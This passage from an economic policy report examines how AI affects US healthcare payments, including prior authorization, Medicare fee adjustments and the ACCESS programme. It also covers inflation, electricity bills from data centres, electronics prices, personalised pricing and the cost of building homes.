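Providers' tools can also raise spending by getting more treatments approved. Insurers initially deny about one request in ten. In Medicare Advantage, only 12% of denials lead to an appeal, but 82% of those appeals succeed. If AI made appeals almost effortless, providers would file many more. A smaller share would probably succeed, because people now tend to appeal the strongest cases, but many patients would still get care that the insurer had wrongly refused.

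That would be good for those patients, but the extra care could easily cost more than the paperwork savings. If AI eliminated the $70 cost of handling a request for a $2,000 scan, one additional scan for every 29 requests would cancel out the savings.

### Approval during the visit

A more promising use of AI is to settle the request while the patient is still with the doctor. Software compares the doctor's order and notes with the insurer's rules, then either approves the order or points out what is missing. For example, if a doctor orders 18 physiotherapy sessions and the guideline supports 12, the system could approve 12 immediately and tell the doctor what information the insurer needs to consider the other six. This could lower costs because each request that is complete the first time avoids another submission, which costs $60 to $80.

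Early results are encouraging but limited. Optum Rx, which manages drug coverage for insurers and employers, worked with the Cleveland Clinic to test a system for approving prescriptions. By its own account, the company had 88% fewer appeals and 68% fewer denials due to missing information. Better paperwork can fix these problems, but the most expensive requests are often those where the doctor and the insurer disagree about what the patient needs.

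PHTI considers these systems far from ready for general use, because each insurer has its own definition of necessary care. A federal rule requires many publicly funded health plans to let providers check requirements and receive decisions electronically by January 2027. More than 50 insurers have promised to answer at least 80% of complete electronic requests in real time by 2027. Both measures should speed up simple requests, but neither requires insurers to cover the same care.

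### Medicare's test

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, has historically not used prior authorization to limit care. CMS is now testing it in a programme called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), which uses AI to help review a small set of services with a high risk of waste.

For Medicare, this adds a new administrative step, so any savings have to come from preventing unnecessary care. At $70 per request for a $2,000 service, the programme would cover its administrative costs if it prevented about one service in every 29 requests. That looks achievable for services that doctors often provide needlessly. But lower spending alone wouldn't show that the test had succeeded, since refusing necessary care also saves money, at least at first. The high success rate of appeals in Medicare Advantage suggests this is a real danger.

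Mehmet Oz, the CMS administrator, told a conference in September 2026 that AI would raise healthcare costs in the short term because it would "turbocharge" existing billing systems, but that the long-term savings would be worth it (Hughes, 2026, *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says*). The evidence on coding supports his short-term forecast. The long-term savings are much less certain because they depend on insurers and Medicare either paying less for work that AI makes easier or dropping some of the rules that create the paperwork.

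## Who keeps the savings when care becomes cheaper to provide?

When AI makes a service cheaper to provide, the provider usually keeps most of the saving at first. Patients, employers and taxpayers benefit only if someone lowers the price or the provider uses the money to treat more people. How soon that happens depends largely on how the provider gets paid.

### One saving under four arrangements

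Suppose a service costs $100 to provide, and AI lowers that to $80 even after the clinic pays for the software.

| Arrangement | Who gets the $20 | When the payer benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Fee for service at a fixed fee | The provider | When the payer cuts the fee |
| Negotiated price, powerful hospital | The hospital keeps about $15 | At the next contract, by about $5 |
| Capitation | The provider | When the payer cuts the amount per patient |
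| Tax-funded system with a fixed budget | Other patients, as extra care | When the government cuts the budget or slows its growth |

Medicare pays doctors fixed fees, so a clinic keeps the savings when software makes a service cheaper to provide. If the fee is $100 and the patient owes 20% of it, the patient pays $20 and Medicare pays $80. If software then cuts the clinic's cost by $20 per service, the clinic's profit rises by $20, and the patient and Medicare still pay the same amounts. Services that doctors bill by the minute are an exception, because they are paid less when they work faster.

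A fixed fee for each service rewards AI that speeds up the service but penalises AI that makes it unnecessary. If software adjusts a patient's blood pressure drugs at home and prevents a $100 visit, the clinic loses $100 in revenue. HFMA's *Fee-for-service payment approach creates obstacles to AI adoption by physicians* (2026) describes research with a similar conclusion. At a workshop described in PHTI's *Payment for Clinical AI* (2026), one clinician complained that reviewing AI recommendations between visits takes time they could spend on a billable visit.

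Private insurers negotiate prices with hospitals. The price falls somewhere between the hospital's cost, *c*, and the most the insurer would pay to keep the hospital in its network, *v*. In a simple bargaining model, the hospital wins a share *b* of the gap:

price = *c* + *b* × (*v* − *c*)

Suppose the insurer would pay up to $180 for a service, and a hospital with few competitors wins three-quarters of the gap between that limit and its cost. If the cost falls from $100 to $80, the price falls from $160 to $155, so the hospital keeps $15 of the $20 saving. If the hospital could win only a quarter of the gap, the price would fall from $120 to $105, and the hospital would keep $5. In this model, the share of the saving passed on to the insurer is 1 − *b*, where *b* is the hospital's share of the gap, so the insurer saves less when the hospital has more bargaining power.

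Many American hospitals are probably closer to the stronger case, since one or two health systems dominate inpatient care in most metropolitan areas. The insurer also has to find out that costs have fallen and insist on a lower price, which Pearson calls one of the hardest changes in the industry. Even then, the $5 goes to the insurer, or to an employer that pays its workers' medical bills directly. Workers benefit if it leads to lower premiums or higher pay. An analysis from USC Schaeffer, a health policy centre, argues that fee-for-service payment and concentrated hospital and insurance markets will probably cause AI to raise total costs in the short to medium term, even as it improves access and quality.

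Under capitation, a clinic also keeps the $20 until the payer lowers the fixed amount per patient. But if AI makes the service unnecessary, the clinic saves the whole cost, so it has a reason to reduce the need for visits as well as speed them up.

Accountable care organisations (ACOs), which are groups of doctors and hospitals, are a halfway arrangement. They still receive Medicare's usual fees, but they also get a share of the savings if total spending on their patients is below a target. In 2024, ACOs earned $4.1 billion from these savings and Medicare saved about $2.5 billion after paying them, according to CMS. Medicare's share was a little under 40% of the combined amount. It saved $2.5 billion again in 2025 (LaPointe, 2026, *Medicare ACO program posts $2.5B in savings as CMS pushes growth*).

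These figures don't show how much AI contributed, and a generous target would make the savings look larger. But under these contracts, taxpayers receive part of any saving without negotiating a new price each time a tool makes care cheaper.

In a tax-funded system such as Britain's NHS, most patients pay nothing for hospital treatment, so cheaper care doesn't lower their bills. If the cost of a treatment falls from $100 to $80, a hospital department with a fixed budget of $1 million can provide 12,500 treatments instead of 10,000. Patients get 2,500 extra treatments and perhaps shorter waits. Taxpayers pay the same unless the government reduces the budget or lets it grow more slowly. NHS England already claims some of the saving in advance by deducting an assumed yearly efficiency gain when it sets the prices it pays hospitals.

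### When cheaper care leads to more care

If the price of the service falls from $100 to $80, a 25% rise in use cancels out the saving.

| | Price | Services | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $100 | 1,000 | $100,000 |
| Price falls, use stays the same | $80 | 1,000 | $80,000 |
| Price falls, use rises 25% | $80 | 1,250 | $100,000 |
| Price stays the same, use rises 25% | $100 | 1,250 | $125,000 |

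Patients alone probably wouldn't increase their use enough to cancel out the savings from lower prices. In the 1970s, the RAND Health Insurance Experiment randomly assigned American families to insurance plans that charged patients different shares of the cost. It found that when care cost patients 10% more, they used about 2% less. At that rate, a 20% price cut would raise use by only about 4%, and spending would fall by about 17%.

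But clinics also influence these decisions. If the fee stays at $100 while the cost falls to $80, the clinic earns an extra $20 every time it provides the service, so it has a reason to offer it more often. PHTI warns that this could drive up total spending. Medical imaging is a likely example. According to an article in AJMC, a managed care journal, if AI makes scans faster to read, doctors may order more of them, find more abnormalities and carry out more follow-up procedures.

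Extra care can be worth its cost. Suppose a scan is worth $90 to a patient, counting both better health and peace of mind. It becomes worth providing when its cost falls from $100 to $80. If the 250 extra services in the table are all like this, patients are better off and spending is unchanged.

Insurance makes it harder to tell useful care from waste, because patients pay only part of the price. A patient who owes 20% of the price of an $80 scan pays $16, and might reasonably accept the scan even if it is worth only $30 to them. Everyone who pays premiums or taxes covers the other $64, so the scan costs $50 more than it is worth.

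### Why faster drug discovery may not make drugs cheaper

AI can help researchers choose which molecules to test, which could make drug discovery faster and cheaper. But by the time a drug goes on sale, the company has already spent the money on research. While a patent stops others from selling the same drug, the company can charge what insurers and governments are willing to pay. If the most profitable price is $10,000 a year, it stays $10,000 whether the research cost $1 billion or $2 billion.

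A drug patent usually lasts 20 years from filing. If the company takes 12 years after filing to bring the drug to market, it has eight years of protected sales. If AI shortens that to nine years, patients get the drug three years earlier and the company has 11 years of protected sales, but cheap copies still can't appear until year 20. Patent extensions and other legal protections can change these dates.

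Once a drug's patent expires, other manufacturers can sell generic copies. When several of them compete, the price often falls by more than 80%, towards the cost of making the drug. Generic manufacturers didn't pay for the original research, so cheaper research doesn't lower their prices. AI could lower generic prices by making manufacturing cheaper.

Faster discovery could still lower the price of patented drugs by increasing competition. If three companies have different drugs for the same disease, an insurer can demand a discount from each in return for covering its drug. This happened with hepatitis C treatments in the mid-2010s. In the long run, faster discovery would also mean more drugs with expired patents. Until then, total drug spending could rise because there would be more new drugs to buy, though some would treat diseases that previously had no treatment.

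Governments can also force prices down before a patent expires. Medicare negotiates prices for some drugs that have been on the market for years. It also collects rebates from manufacturers that raise certain drug prices faster than inflation, according to CMS's *Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule* (2026). But the rebates limit only price increases after launch, so a company that spent less on research can still launch its drug at a high price.

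### Medicare's efficiency adjustment

In January 2026, Medicare began cutting doctors' fees on the assumption that doctors become more productive over time. Medicare bases its fee for each service on relative value units (RVUs), which cover the doctor's work, the practice's expenses and malpractice insurance. The new "efficiency adjustment" cut the work RVUs by 2.5% for nearly all services that doctors don't bill by time. Medicare will recalculate the cut every three years, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Dive Into the 2026 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule* (2025).

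This adjustment is much too small to capture a large saving from AI. If work accounts for half of a $100 fee, the adjustment lowers the fee by $1.25. If CMS repeated the same cut every three years and nothing else changed, the fee would take almost 60 years to reach $80.

Taxpayers don't get the $1.25 either. Medicare has to keep total spending roughly the same when it changes RVUs, so it raised the payment per RVU by 0.49% to compensate, according to a summary republished by the medical society UHMS. The adjustment therefore mostly moves money from doctors who perform procedures to doctors who bill by time. Fees for most doctors will fall by an average of 2.31% in 2027, but KFF's *Medicare Physician Payments* (2026) attributes most of the drop to the end of a one-year increase that Congress passed in 2025.

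The adjustment is also poorly targeted. CMS based the 2.5% on five years of a productivity measure for the whole economy, not on how long particular procedures take. AEI's *AI’s Uncertain Cost Effects in Health Care* (2025) notes that healthcare productivity has long grown more slowly than average. The cut may therefore be too large for an operation that takes as long as it always has, and far too small for a scan that AI now reads in seconds.

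### Revaluing the services that AI speeds up

A more precise approach would be to lower the fee only for services that have become quicker or cheaper. To do that, Medicare needs reliable data on how long each service takes. It has relied on American Medical Association (AMA) surveys, which CMS criticises for low response rates and results that often conflict with other data.

Fees can be slow to change even when good data exist. Medicare's fee for an operation often includes follow-up visits. CMS has several years of data showing that these visits don't take place, yet it still pays for them. In July 2026 it asked how to correct this. It also proposed revaluing remote monitoring, in which devices send patients' readings to a clinic, because the devices may cost less than it first estimated. And it asked how payments for primary care should account for technology.

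Proposed cuts can also shrink before they take effect. In July, CMS proposed halving the payment for the cheaper service when a doctor bills for a visit and a procedure on the same day, because some of the work overlaps. The final rule in November cut that payment by 20%, and only for minor procedures. For a $100 procedure and an $80 visit, Medicare and the patient will together save $16 instead of $40.

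PHTI's workshop participants proposed building cuts into payments for AI from the start. Payments would begin high enough to encourage clinics to adopt a tool, then fall as more clinics used it and its running costs declined. This would avoid a dispute over each cut, but Medicare would have to predict how quickly costs would fall or keep measuring them.

### Paying for results

The most ambitious attempt to pass savings on to payers is ACCESS (Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions), a ten-year Medicare programme that began in July 2026 with more than 150 participating organisations. It pays them a fixed amount per patient per year to manage a chronic condition. They decide how much of the work to give to staff or software, and they don't have to use AI.

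The maximum payments appear in CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets*:

| Condition | First year | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure, high cholesterol, obesity or prediabetes | $360 | $180 |
| Diabetes, kidney disease or heart disease caused by clogged arteries | $420 | $210 |
| Chronic muscle or joint pain | $180 | None |
| Depression or anxiety | $180 | $90 |

For a patient with high blood pressure, Medicare pays $288 of the $360 and the patient owes $72, though the organisation can choose not to collect the patient's share. Medicare pays $144 during the year and holds back the other $144 until the year ends. For the organisation to receive all of it, at least half of its patients must meet every required target. For blood pressure, the target is a systolic reading (the higher number) below 130 or at least 15 points lower than at the start. Medicare can also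 reduce the payment if too many patients get similar care elsewhere.

These rates pay for little of a clinician's time. If a clinician costs $120 an hour, $360 pays for three hours a year, with nothing left for software or equipment. The later rate pays for an hour and a half. An organisation that can automate most of the routine monitoring is much more likely to make a profit.

Medicare pays less for ACCESS after the first year, but that doesn't guarantee lower overall spending. Suppose a patient would otherwise have had two $100 visits a year for high blood pressure. If ACCESS replaced both, Medicare would spend $160 more in the first year and $20 less in each later year, so it would break even at the end of the ninth year. It could break even sooner if better blood pressure control prevented strokes or hospital stays. Drugs, laboratory tests and scans are extra.

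The targets may also reward improvements that would have happened anyway. People often seek treatment when their blood pressure is unusually high, so some readings would fall even without the programme. A fair test would compare ACCESS patients with similar people outside the programme.

ACCESS has no results yet, because the first patients won't complete their 12 months until July 2027. Even so, CMS will add chronic lung disease, substance use disorder and help with quitting tobacco in 2027, according to *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027* (Vaidya, 2026). Insurers that cover 165 million Americans have promised to adopt a similar approach by 2028. According to CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions*, ACCESS can become permanent only if it improves quality without raising costs or cuts costs without harming quality. It could therefore qualify without saving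 any money.

### Would lower fees discourage providers from using AI?

If Medicare cuts the fee to $80 as soon as a clinic gets its costs down to $80, the clinic gains nothing and may lose what it spent installing the software. Clinics that expect this may not buy the software. PHTI's participants warned that providers could respond to lower rates by avoiding AI or switching to more profitable services. Providers could also make up some of the loss by billing for more complex care.

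One reply is that Medicare could delay the fee cut until clinics have recovered their investment in AI. Suppose a clinic provides the service 1,000 times a year and AI saves it $20,000 annually. In the NBER estimate, Sahni and colleagues put the initial cost of AI at 1 to 1.5 times the annual saving, or $20,000 to $30,000 here. If the fee stayed at $100 for three years, the clinic would save $60,000, leaving it $30,000 to $40,000 ahead after the initial cost.

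Another option is to base the fee on average costs across all clinics. If half of clinics use AI and the average cost is $90, Medicare could pay everyone $90. A clinic with AI would make $10 per service, and one without it would lose $10. A clinic would still gain $20 per service by adopting AI, because its own choice barely changes the average. Medicare's efficiency adjustment works partly like this, since it lowers fees whether or not a doctor uses AI.

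Some clinics, especially small or rural ones, can't easily adopt AI. If their fees fall below their costs, they may see fewer Medicare patients or close. The AMA argues in *Understanding the Medicare Physician Fee Schedule 2026* that the efficiency adjustment could lengthen waits and make it harder to see some specialists. Doctors have an interest in opposing pay cuts, but they also have less protection against rising costs than hospitals do. Hospitals get a yearly increase for inflation alongside their productivity cuts, while doctors' fees have no strong equivalent, according to McDermott+'s *CMS proposes productivity-based adjustment to physician work values for CY 2026*.

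Generous payment doesn't guarantee adoption either. PHTI cites a survey of 276 organisations with ACO contracts, which let them profit from lowering the cost of care. Only a third had adopted digital tools for a common, high-priority chronic condition, and those that did used them alongside ordinary care rather than in place of it. Most providers deal with several insurers that pay in different ways, so reorganising a clinic to suit one contract may not be worthwhile.

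ACCESS gives early evidence of how companies respond to low rates. Axios reports that some of the largest digital health companies have not joined, possibly because they were built around fee-for-service payments and can't earn enough per patient. Brandon Ballinger, whose company Empirical Health is taking part, says the rates are workable if software provides most of the care and doctors supervise it. If he is right, low rates may still encourage the use of AI, but mainly at new companies. Existing clinics have less reason to join, because participants can't bill Medicare separately for the patients they enrol.

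## Has AI raised or lowered household prices so far?

AI has probably raised household prices slightly so far. By broad estimates, it has added roughly 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points to US inflation, the rate at which prices rise over a year. Total inflation was 3.7% in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *US consumer prices rise 0.4% in October from prior month* (2026).

The costs of AI come before most of the savings. Companies have to build data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI, before other businesses can use AI to work faster. The four largest investors alone expected to spend $720 billion in 2026, mostly on data centres. In *AI and the economy*, Philip Jefferson, vice chair of the Federal Reserve (the Fed, the US central bank), expects AI to lower some production costs but notes that data centres compete with other businesses for land, energy and other inputs.

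### What the AI build-out has added to inflation

Wallace's *AI is making your life more expensive. Here's how* (July 2026) gives the best-known estimate, that AI added 0.2 percentage points to US inflation. Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's Analytics, told Wallace that because of AI, households had to spend just over $375 more than a year earlier to buy the same things.

Zandi did not explain how he calculated the two figures, and they are hard to reconcile. For the average household, 0.2% of a year's spending is only $164. He may have used a broader measure of spending that includes medical care paid for by employers and governments.

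Many economists expected a larger effect, with AI investment adding about half a percentage point to core prices, which exclude food and energy, by the end of 2026, according to *Massive data center buildout poses latest inflation threat for consumers* (Rugaber, 2026). The effect of oil is much larger still. Gasoline prices rose 37.4% in the year to October, which by itself added more than a percentage point to inflation.

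Abo-Zaid (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Inflation*, looks back much further. Abo-Zaid, an economist at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, built a quarterly index of AI activity from four ingredients: investment in computers, software and research; the accumulated stock of such assets; data-centre construction; and AI patents. The next step was to measure how inflation moved in quarters when the index rose:

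AI contribution = *β* × change in the index

Here *β* is the average increase in inflation that accompanied a one-unit increase in the index. If *β* were 0.5 and the index rose by 0.4, AI would contribute 0.2 percentage points to inflation. Abo-Zaid found an average contribution of about that size for 2007 to 2025, with larger contributions in recent years.

Abo-Zaid acknowledges that this is an association, and it is probably not a very informative one. Most of the computers and software that businesses bought in 2007 had little to do with AI. Businesses also invest more when the economy is booming, and prices tend to rise faster then anyway. The result also depends heavily on which measures are used. Using only the stock of assets gives a contribution of nearly one percentage point, while using only patents shows no clear effect.

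### How data centres raise electricity bills

Data centres can raise the bills of households that never use AI. In a wholesale power market, grid operators use the cheapest plants first and pay every plant the price of the most expensive one they need.

Suppose a region uses 100 megawatt-hours of electricity in an hour, and the most expensive plant it needs charges $40 per megawatt-hour. Every plant receives that price, so the region pays $4,000. A new data centre then needs another five megawatt-hours, which only a plant charging $44 can supply. Every plant now receives $44, so the existing customers pay $4,400 for the same electricity. Wholesale power makes up about half of the retail price, so this 10% increase would raise household bills by about 5%.

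*Data center boom expected to raise electricity component of PCE inflation*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas paper by Kay, Kilian and Taylor, estimates this effect for the whole country. Their model divides the US grid into 22 regions and calculates the cheapest way for the available power plants to meet demand each hour. They don't know how many of the planned data centres companies will build, because companies often apply in several places for the same project. They assume that 60% of the planned capacity connects to the grid in their middle scenarios and 30% in their lowest.

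Across these scenarios, data centres add between 0.04 and 0.13 percentage points to inflation in 2030. Electricity is only 1.27% of spending in the price index used, so an extra 0.13 points means electricity prices are about 10% higher. A household that had been paying $150 a month would pay $15 more.

The model assumes that regulators let suppliers pass on the whole wholesale increase within a year, so actual bills may rise later. It also assumes that developers build the wind and solar farms they have planned. With no new onshore wind and only a quarter of the planned solar growth, the effect in 2030 nearly doubles. If companies built every planned data centre and ran it constantly at full capacity, the effect would be 1.02 points, but Kay and colleagues consider that highly implausible.

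Households in some regions also pay capacity charges, which fund payments to power plants for being available when demand peaks. PJM, the largest US grid operator, serves about 67 million people from Illinois to Virginia and sets these charges by auction. *The AI boom's hidden electricity bill* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that PJM's July 2026 auction for 2028–29 hit the price cap of $325 per megawatt per day. Even at that price, PJM secured 6.8 gigawatts less than it needs for a reliable supply.

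For a household that accounts for 3 kilowatts of peak demand, $325 per megawatt-day comes to about $356 a year. Without the cap, the price would have been about $555 per megawatt-day, and the household's share would have been about $607 a year. PJM's market monitor attributes $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in total charges to demand from data centres. Data centres pay some of that, but the higher price applies to everyone.

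### Who pays for the new power supply

New power plants and lines are another cost. Data centres usually pay a fee to connect to the grid, but according to Kay and colleagues, these fees are modest and leave existing customers to pay for much of the expansion. Moody's Ratings, which assesses credit risk for investors, criticised PJM's system because it spreads the cost of new supply across all customers. Some other US power markets make large new users sign contracts to repay the cost of the plants and lines built for them.

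Microsoft and Anthropic have promised to pay for connecting their data centres to the grid, and in February 2026 two senators introduced a bill to keep data-centre costs off household bills. It is still unclear how much the companies' promises will save households. A connection payment covers new lines and equipment, but it doesn't stop the wholesale price of electricity from rising when a data centre starts using power.

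Businesses pay more for electricity too, and they may pass the cost on. *Middle-class Americans are paying for the data center and AI boom* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs forecast that these passed-on costs would add 0.1 percentage points to core inflation in both 2026 and 2027, and 0.05 in 2028. The largest part would come from medical and food services, so data centres may be making healthcare slightly more expensive. But the forecast covers all increases in electricity prices, including those caused by an ageing grid, extreme weather and expensive natural gas. Goldman also expects poorer households to lose the most, because electricity takes a larger share of their spending.

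AI could offset some of these costs by helping to run the grid. Better forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine would let operators keep fewer plants on standby. Software could also move some data-centre work to quieter hours, though the benefit may be limited. In the Dallas Fed model, data centres' effect on inflation is only slightly smaller when their demand is spread evenly through the day than when it is concentrated in business hours. Moving work might do more to reduce capacity charges, which depend on demand at the busiest times.

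### The latest prices

Electricity prices were 5.9% higher in May 2026 than a year earlier, while consumer prices overall were up 4.2%. Since then, electricity prices have risen more slowly. The table shows how much prices changed between April and October, calculated from the monthly figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026).

| Category | Change, April to October 2026 |
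|---|---|
| All items | 1.6% |
| Housing (shelter) | 1.5% |
| Medical care services | 1.4% |
| Electricity | 0.6% |
| Groceries | 0.5% |

Most of the electricity increase came in October, when prices rose 0.9%, the largest monthly rise since April. The bureau can't calculate a yearly change for October because a government shutdown stopped it from collecting most prices in October 2025.

AI's effect is much clearer in computer prices. Prices of personal computers and related equipment rose 9.7% in a year (Levin, 2026, *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed*). The increase has since accelerated to an annualized rate of 25% in the three months to October, or nearly 6% over that period (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. Computer and Peripheral Prices Rise at a 25% Annualized Pace*). Smartphone prices rose in October at the fastest pace on record (Rugaber, 2026, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with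 AI's potential economic impact*).

These increases are unusual because official computer prices normally fall. If a new laptop costs the same as last year's model but is more powerful, statisticians count that as a price cut.

Electronics prices have risen mainly because of a shortage of memory chips. The specialised memory in AI data centres uses silicon wafers that would otherwise be made into memory for laptops and phones. JPMorgan Chase estimates that some memory chips will cost up to five times as much at the end of 2026 as in 2024. Apple blamed the shortage when it raised the price of a high-end MacBook from $1,699 to $1,999. Households that buy no electronics in a given year are hardly affected.

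The shortage may not last. Micron and SK hynix, two large memory manufacturers, plan to open new factories in 2027 and 2028. Levin points out that a slowdown in AI investment would free up wafers sooner.

Software has also become more expensive. Wallace reports that Microsoft raised the price of its personal Office 365 subscription by 43%, after keeping it steady for a decade, and added its AI tool, Copilot. Some customers may find Copilot worth the money, but someone who only wants to write letters pays more without benefiting.

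### Have prices risen more slowly where businesses use AI?

The best evidence that AI may be holding prices down comes from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the agency that calculates US GDP. *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) compares 61 private industries from 1997 to 2023. It uses a government survey of businesses to identify the quarter of industries that used AI most, then checks whether, starting in 2022, price growth changed differently in those industries than in the rest.

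| Average yearly price growth | 1997–2021 | 2022–23 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industries that use AI most | 1.2% | 2.3% | +1.1 points |
| Other industries | 2.2% | 5.6% | +3.4 points |

Price growth sped up in both groups, but by 2.3 percentage points less in the industries that use AI most. This comparison of changes, like the one in the five-centre study of AI scribes, accounts for fixed differences between the groups but not for other events that affected them differently at the same time.

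Many such events happened in 2022 and 2023, as the economy recovered from the pandemic. For example, pay for workers without a university degree rose quickly. These workers account for about 19% of the value of output in the other industries, but only 9% in those that use AI most. Slower growth in the cost of these workers accounts for about 0.7 of the 2.3 points. AI might have reduced demand for their work, but the difference could also have appeared without AI.

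The timing is another reason for doubt, because generative AI only took off in late 2022 and few businesses could have used it to cut costs for most of the period. Highfill and Samuels found a similar gap of 2.4 points when they defined the AI group by which industries were using AI in 2018. Older kinds of AI may have lowered costs, or these industries may differ from the rest in ways that mattered after the pandemic. Only 11 of the 61 industries are in the AI group, so unusual price changes in a few of them could have a large effect.

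Highfill and Samuels state that their results don't show causation. They also gave every industry equal weight, regardless of size, and included the prices industries charge other businesses as well as consumers. The 2.3-point gap therefore doesn't show whether AI cut household inflation, or by how much.

The paper also provides little evidence about essential services. It does not list the industries in its AI group, but they spend far more on graduates than on other workers, buy few materials, and make unusually heavy use of "entertainment originals" such as films and recordings. Those costs seem more typical of publishing, software and professional services than of hospitals, nurseries or home building.

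Abo-Zaid made a similar comparison and found the opposite. After late 2022, producer prices rose about 0.75 to 1 percentage point a year faster in industries whose work AI is better suited to do. The results may differ because Abo-Zaid grouped industries by the kinds of tasks their workers do, while the BEA paper used reports of actual AI use. An industry can be well suited to AI and still use little of it. Abo-Zaid also cites a European study in which industries with more AI adoption had lower producer-price inflation, as in the BEA paper. For now, the evidence that AI has lowered prices anywhere is suggestive at best.

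### Kevin Warsh's case for lower inflation

Kevin Warsh, who became chair of the Fed in May 2026, has been the most prominent person to argue that AI will hold prices down. In a newspaper column in November 2025, he predicted that AI would be "a significant disinflationary force", meaning it would slow the rise in prices.

AI could slow price increases by making workers more productive. If wages grow 3.5% a year and output per hour grows 1.5%, the labour cost of each unit rises by about 2%. If AI raises growth in output per hour to 2.5%, that cost rises by only 1%, and businesses can raise prices more slowly without losing money. The Fed could then keep interest rates lower without causing inflation.

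Higher productivity doesn't automatically lead to lower prices, as State Street, an investment firm, points out. If wages start growing at 4.5% because workers have become more productive, labour costs per unit still rise by 2%. Businesses may also keep the savings as profit, just as hospitals can when insurers don't negotiate lower prices.

In a note quoted in Axios' *The messy interplay between AI, productivity and inflation*, David Kelly of JPMorgan Asset Management says most companies are unlikely to have made significant savings from the newest AI models, and even less likely to have passed them on to consumers.

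Several of Warsh's colleagues at the Fed object mainly to the timing. Philadelphia Fed president Anna Paulson argued in March that any big productivity gains probably lie mostly in the future, according to Bloomberg Government's *Fed's Paulson Says Productivity Gains From AI Still to Be Seen* (2026). She has since added that AI's effect on productivity is unclear but "its effect on prices is not". The St. Louis Fed's president, a self-described AI optimist, takes a similar view in the bank's *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*. He adds that rising AI share prices have made some households richer, so they spend more and add to demand before the productivity gains arrive.

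Warsh now sounds less certain. In an August speech, *In Our Time*, Warsh (2026) left open whether and when AI would cause a lasting rise in productivity. He also asked how much of the gain would go at first to AI companies, chipmakers and energy producers, and how much would eventually reach businesses and consumers. Rugaber reports that in November Warsh discussed the risk of job losses and a fall in the stock market but did not mention inflation.

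Both sides could be right, because Warsh's prediction is mostly about the long run and his critics are mostly describing the present. But households may pay for current inflation through higher interest rates as well as higher prices. The Fed raised its main rate by a quarter of a percentage point in September, and many officials have signalled support for further increases. If the rate on a new $300,000 mortgage rose by the same amount, first-year interest would rise by about $750, compared with the $164 that an extra 0.2% on prices would cost the average household.

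AI could keep interest rates high even if inflation falls. Jefferson argued in November that faster productivity growth would make businesses want to invest more, and that their demand for loans could push rates up.

### Software that charges shoppers different prices

AI could also raise prices even if costs stay the same, by helping shops work out how much each customer is willing to pay. Suppose a box of cereal costs a shop $3 to supply, and one shopper would pay up to $6 for it and another up to $5. If the shop has to charge both the same price, its best price is $5, because both shoppers buy and it makes a total profit of $4. If software can tell the shop what each would pay, it can charge the first shopper a dollar more for the same cereal and make $5.

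Personal prices can also help some people. If the second shopper would pay only $4, the shop's best single price is $6, so that shopper buys nothing. With personal prices, the shop sells that shopper a box for $4. The shop gains in both cases, but the average price rises in the first and falls in the second.

Testers can check whether a shop charges customers different prices by having volunteers look up the same groceries in its app at the same moment. If five people see $4.00 for a cereal and five see $4.40, it does. But this doesn't show that groceries have become more expensive, because everyone may have paid the average, $4.20, before. To find out, testers would need the earlier price or the price at a similar shop that doesn't use the pricing software.

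They would also need to repeat the test with the same volunteers. If the same person sees the higher price every time, the shop may be using information about that person. If the higher price moves randomly from person to person, the shop is more likely testing how much shoppers in general will pay.

Evidence from companies gives some reason to worry that AI pricing tools raise prices. Adams and colleagues, cited by Abo-Zaid, used job advertisements to identify companies that had adopted these tools. These companies' markups, the gap between their prices and their costs, grew faster than other companies'. Their sales and workforces also grew faster, so successful companies may simply have been more likely to buy the tools. Another study cited by Abo-Zaid found that pricing algorithms that learn by trial and error can keep prices above the competitive level during inflation. Landlords also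 use pricing software to set rents.

If such software is raising grocery prices in general, the effect is too small to stand out in the official figures, which show a rise of only 0.5% between April and October. But a national average would not reveal whether some shoppers are paying more so that others can pay less.

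## Can AI make housing cheaper?

Housing takes about a third of the average US household's spending, so cutting housing costs by 1% would save that household $278 a year. AI can speed up design and permits, but they are only a small part of the price of a new home. Larger savings would have to come from the building work, where productivity has fallen for half a century. Where zoning limits the number of homes, landowners may keep most of the savings. Rent-setting software has probably raised some tenants' rents.

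### What the price of a new home pays for

*Cost of Constructing a Home* (Lynch, 2025) reports a survey of builders for the National Association of Home Builders (NAHB), an industry lobby. The typical house in the survey sold for $665,298 in 2024. The survey doesn't separate labour from materials, so the table uses an estimate by two University of Chicago economists that labour accounts for 41.9% of construction companies' revenue (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2022, *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector*).

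| Part of the price | Amount | Share | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials and other purchases | about $233,000 | 35% | Some waste |
| Building labour | about $168,000 | 25% | Hours of work, through robots and better scheduling |
| Land, ready to build on | $91,057 | 14% | Very little |
| Builder's profit | $72,971 | 11% | Nothing directly |
| Overheads, marketing and sales commission | $62,836 | 9% | Office and sales work |
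| Permit, impact and utility fees | $20,267 | 3% | The city's processing costs |
| Finance | $10,220 | 1.5% | The length of the loan |
| Design and engineering | $6,480 | 1% | Drafting and checking |

Only 41 builders gave usable answers, and their houses cost much more than the national average. The labour figure is probably too low because "other purchases" includes some work by subcontractors.

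### What faster design and permits would save

The average new home cost $499,500 in January 2026, so design at 1% of the price would cost about $5,000. Lynch (2026) estimates in *Government Regulation in the Price of a New Home* that regulatory delays add $4,112, mostly in loan costs. These delays average about seven months while a developer prepares the land and six weeks during construction.

If AI halved the costs of design and delays, the home would be about $4,500 cheaper, or 0.9%. A buyer who borrowed that much less at 6% over 30 years would save $27 a month. Even eliminating both costs would lower the price by only 1.8%.

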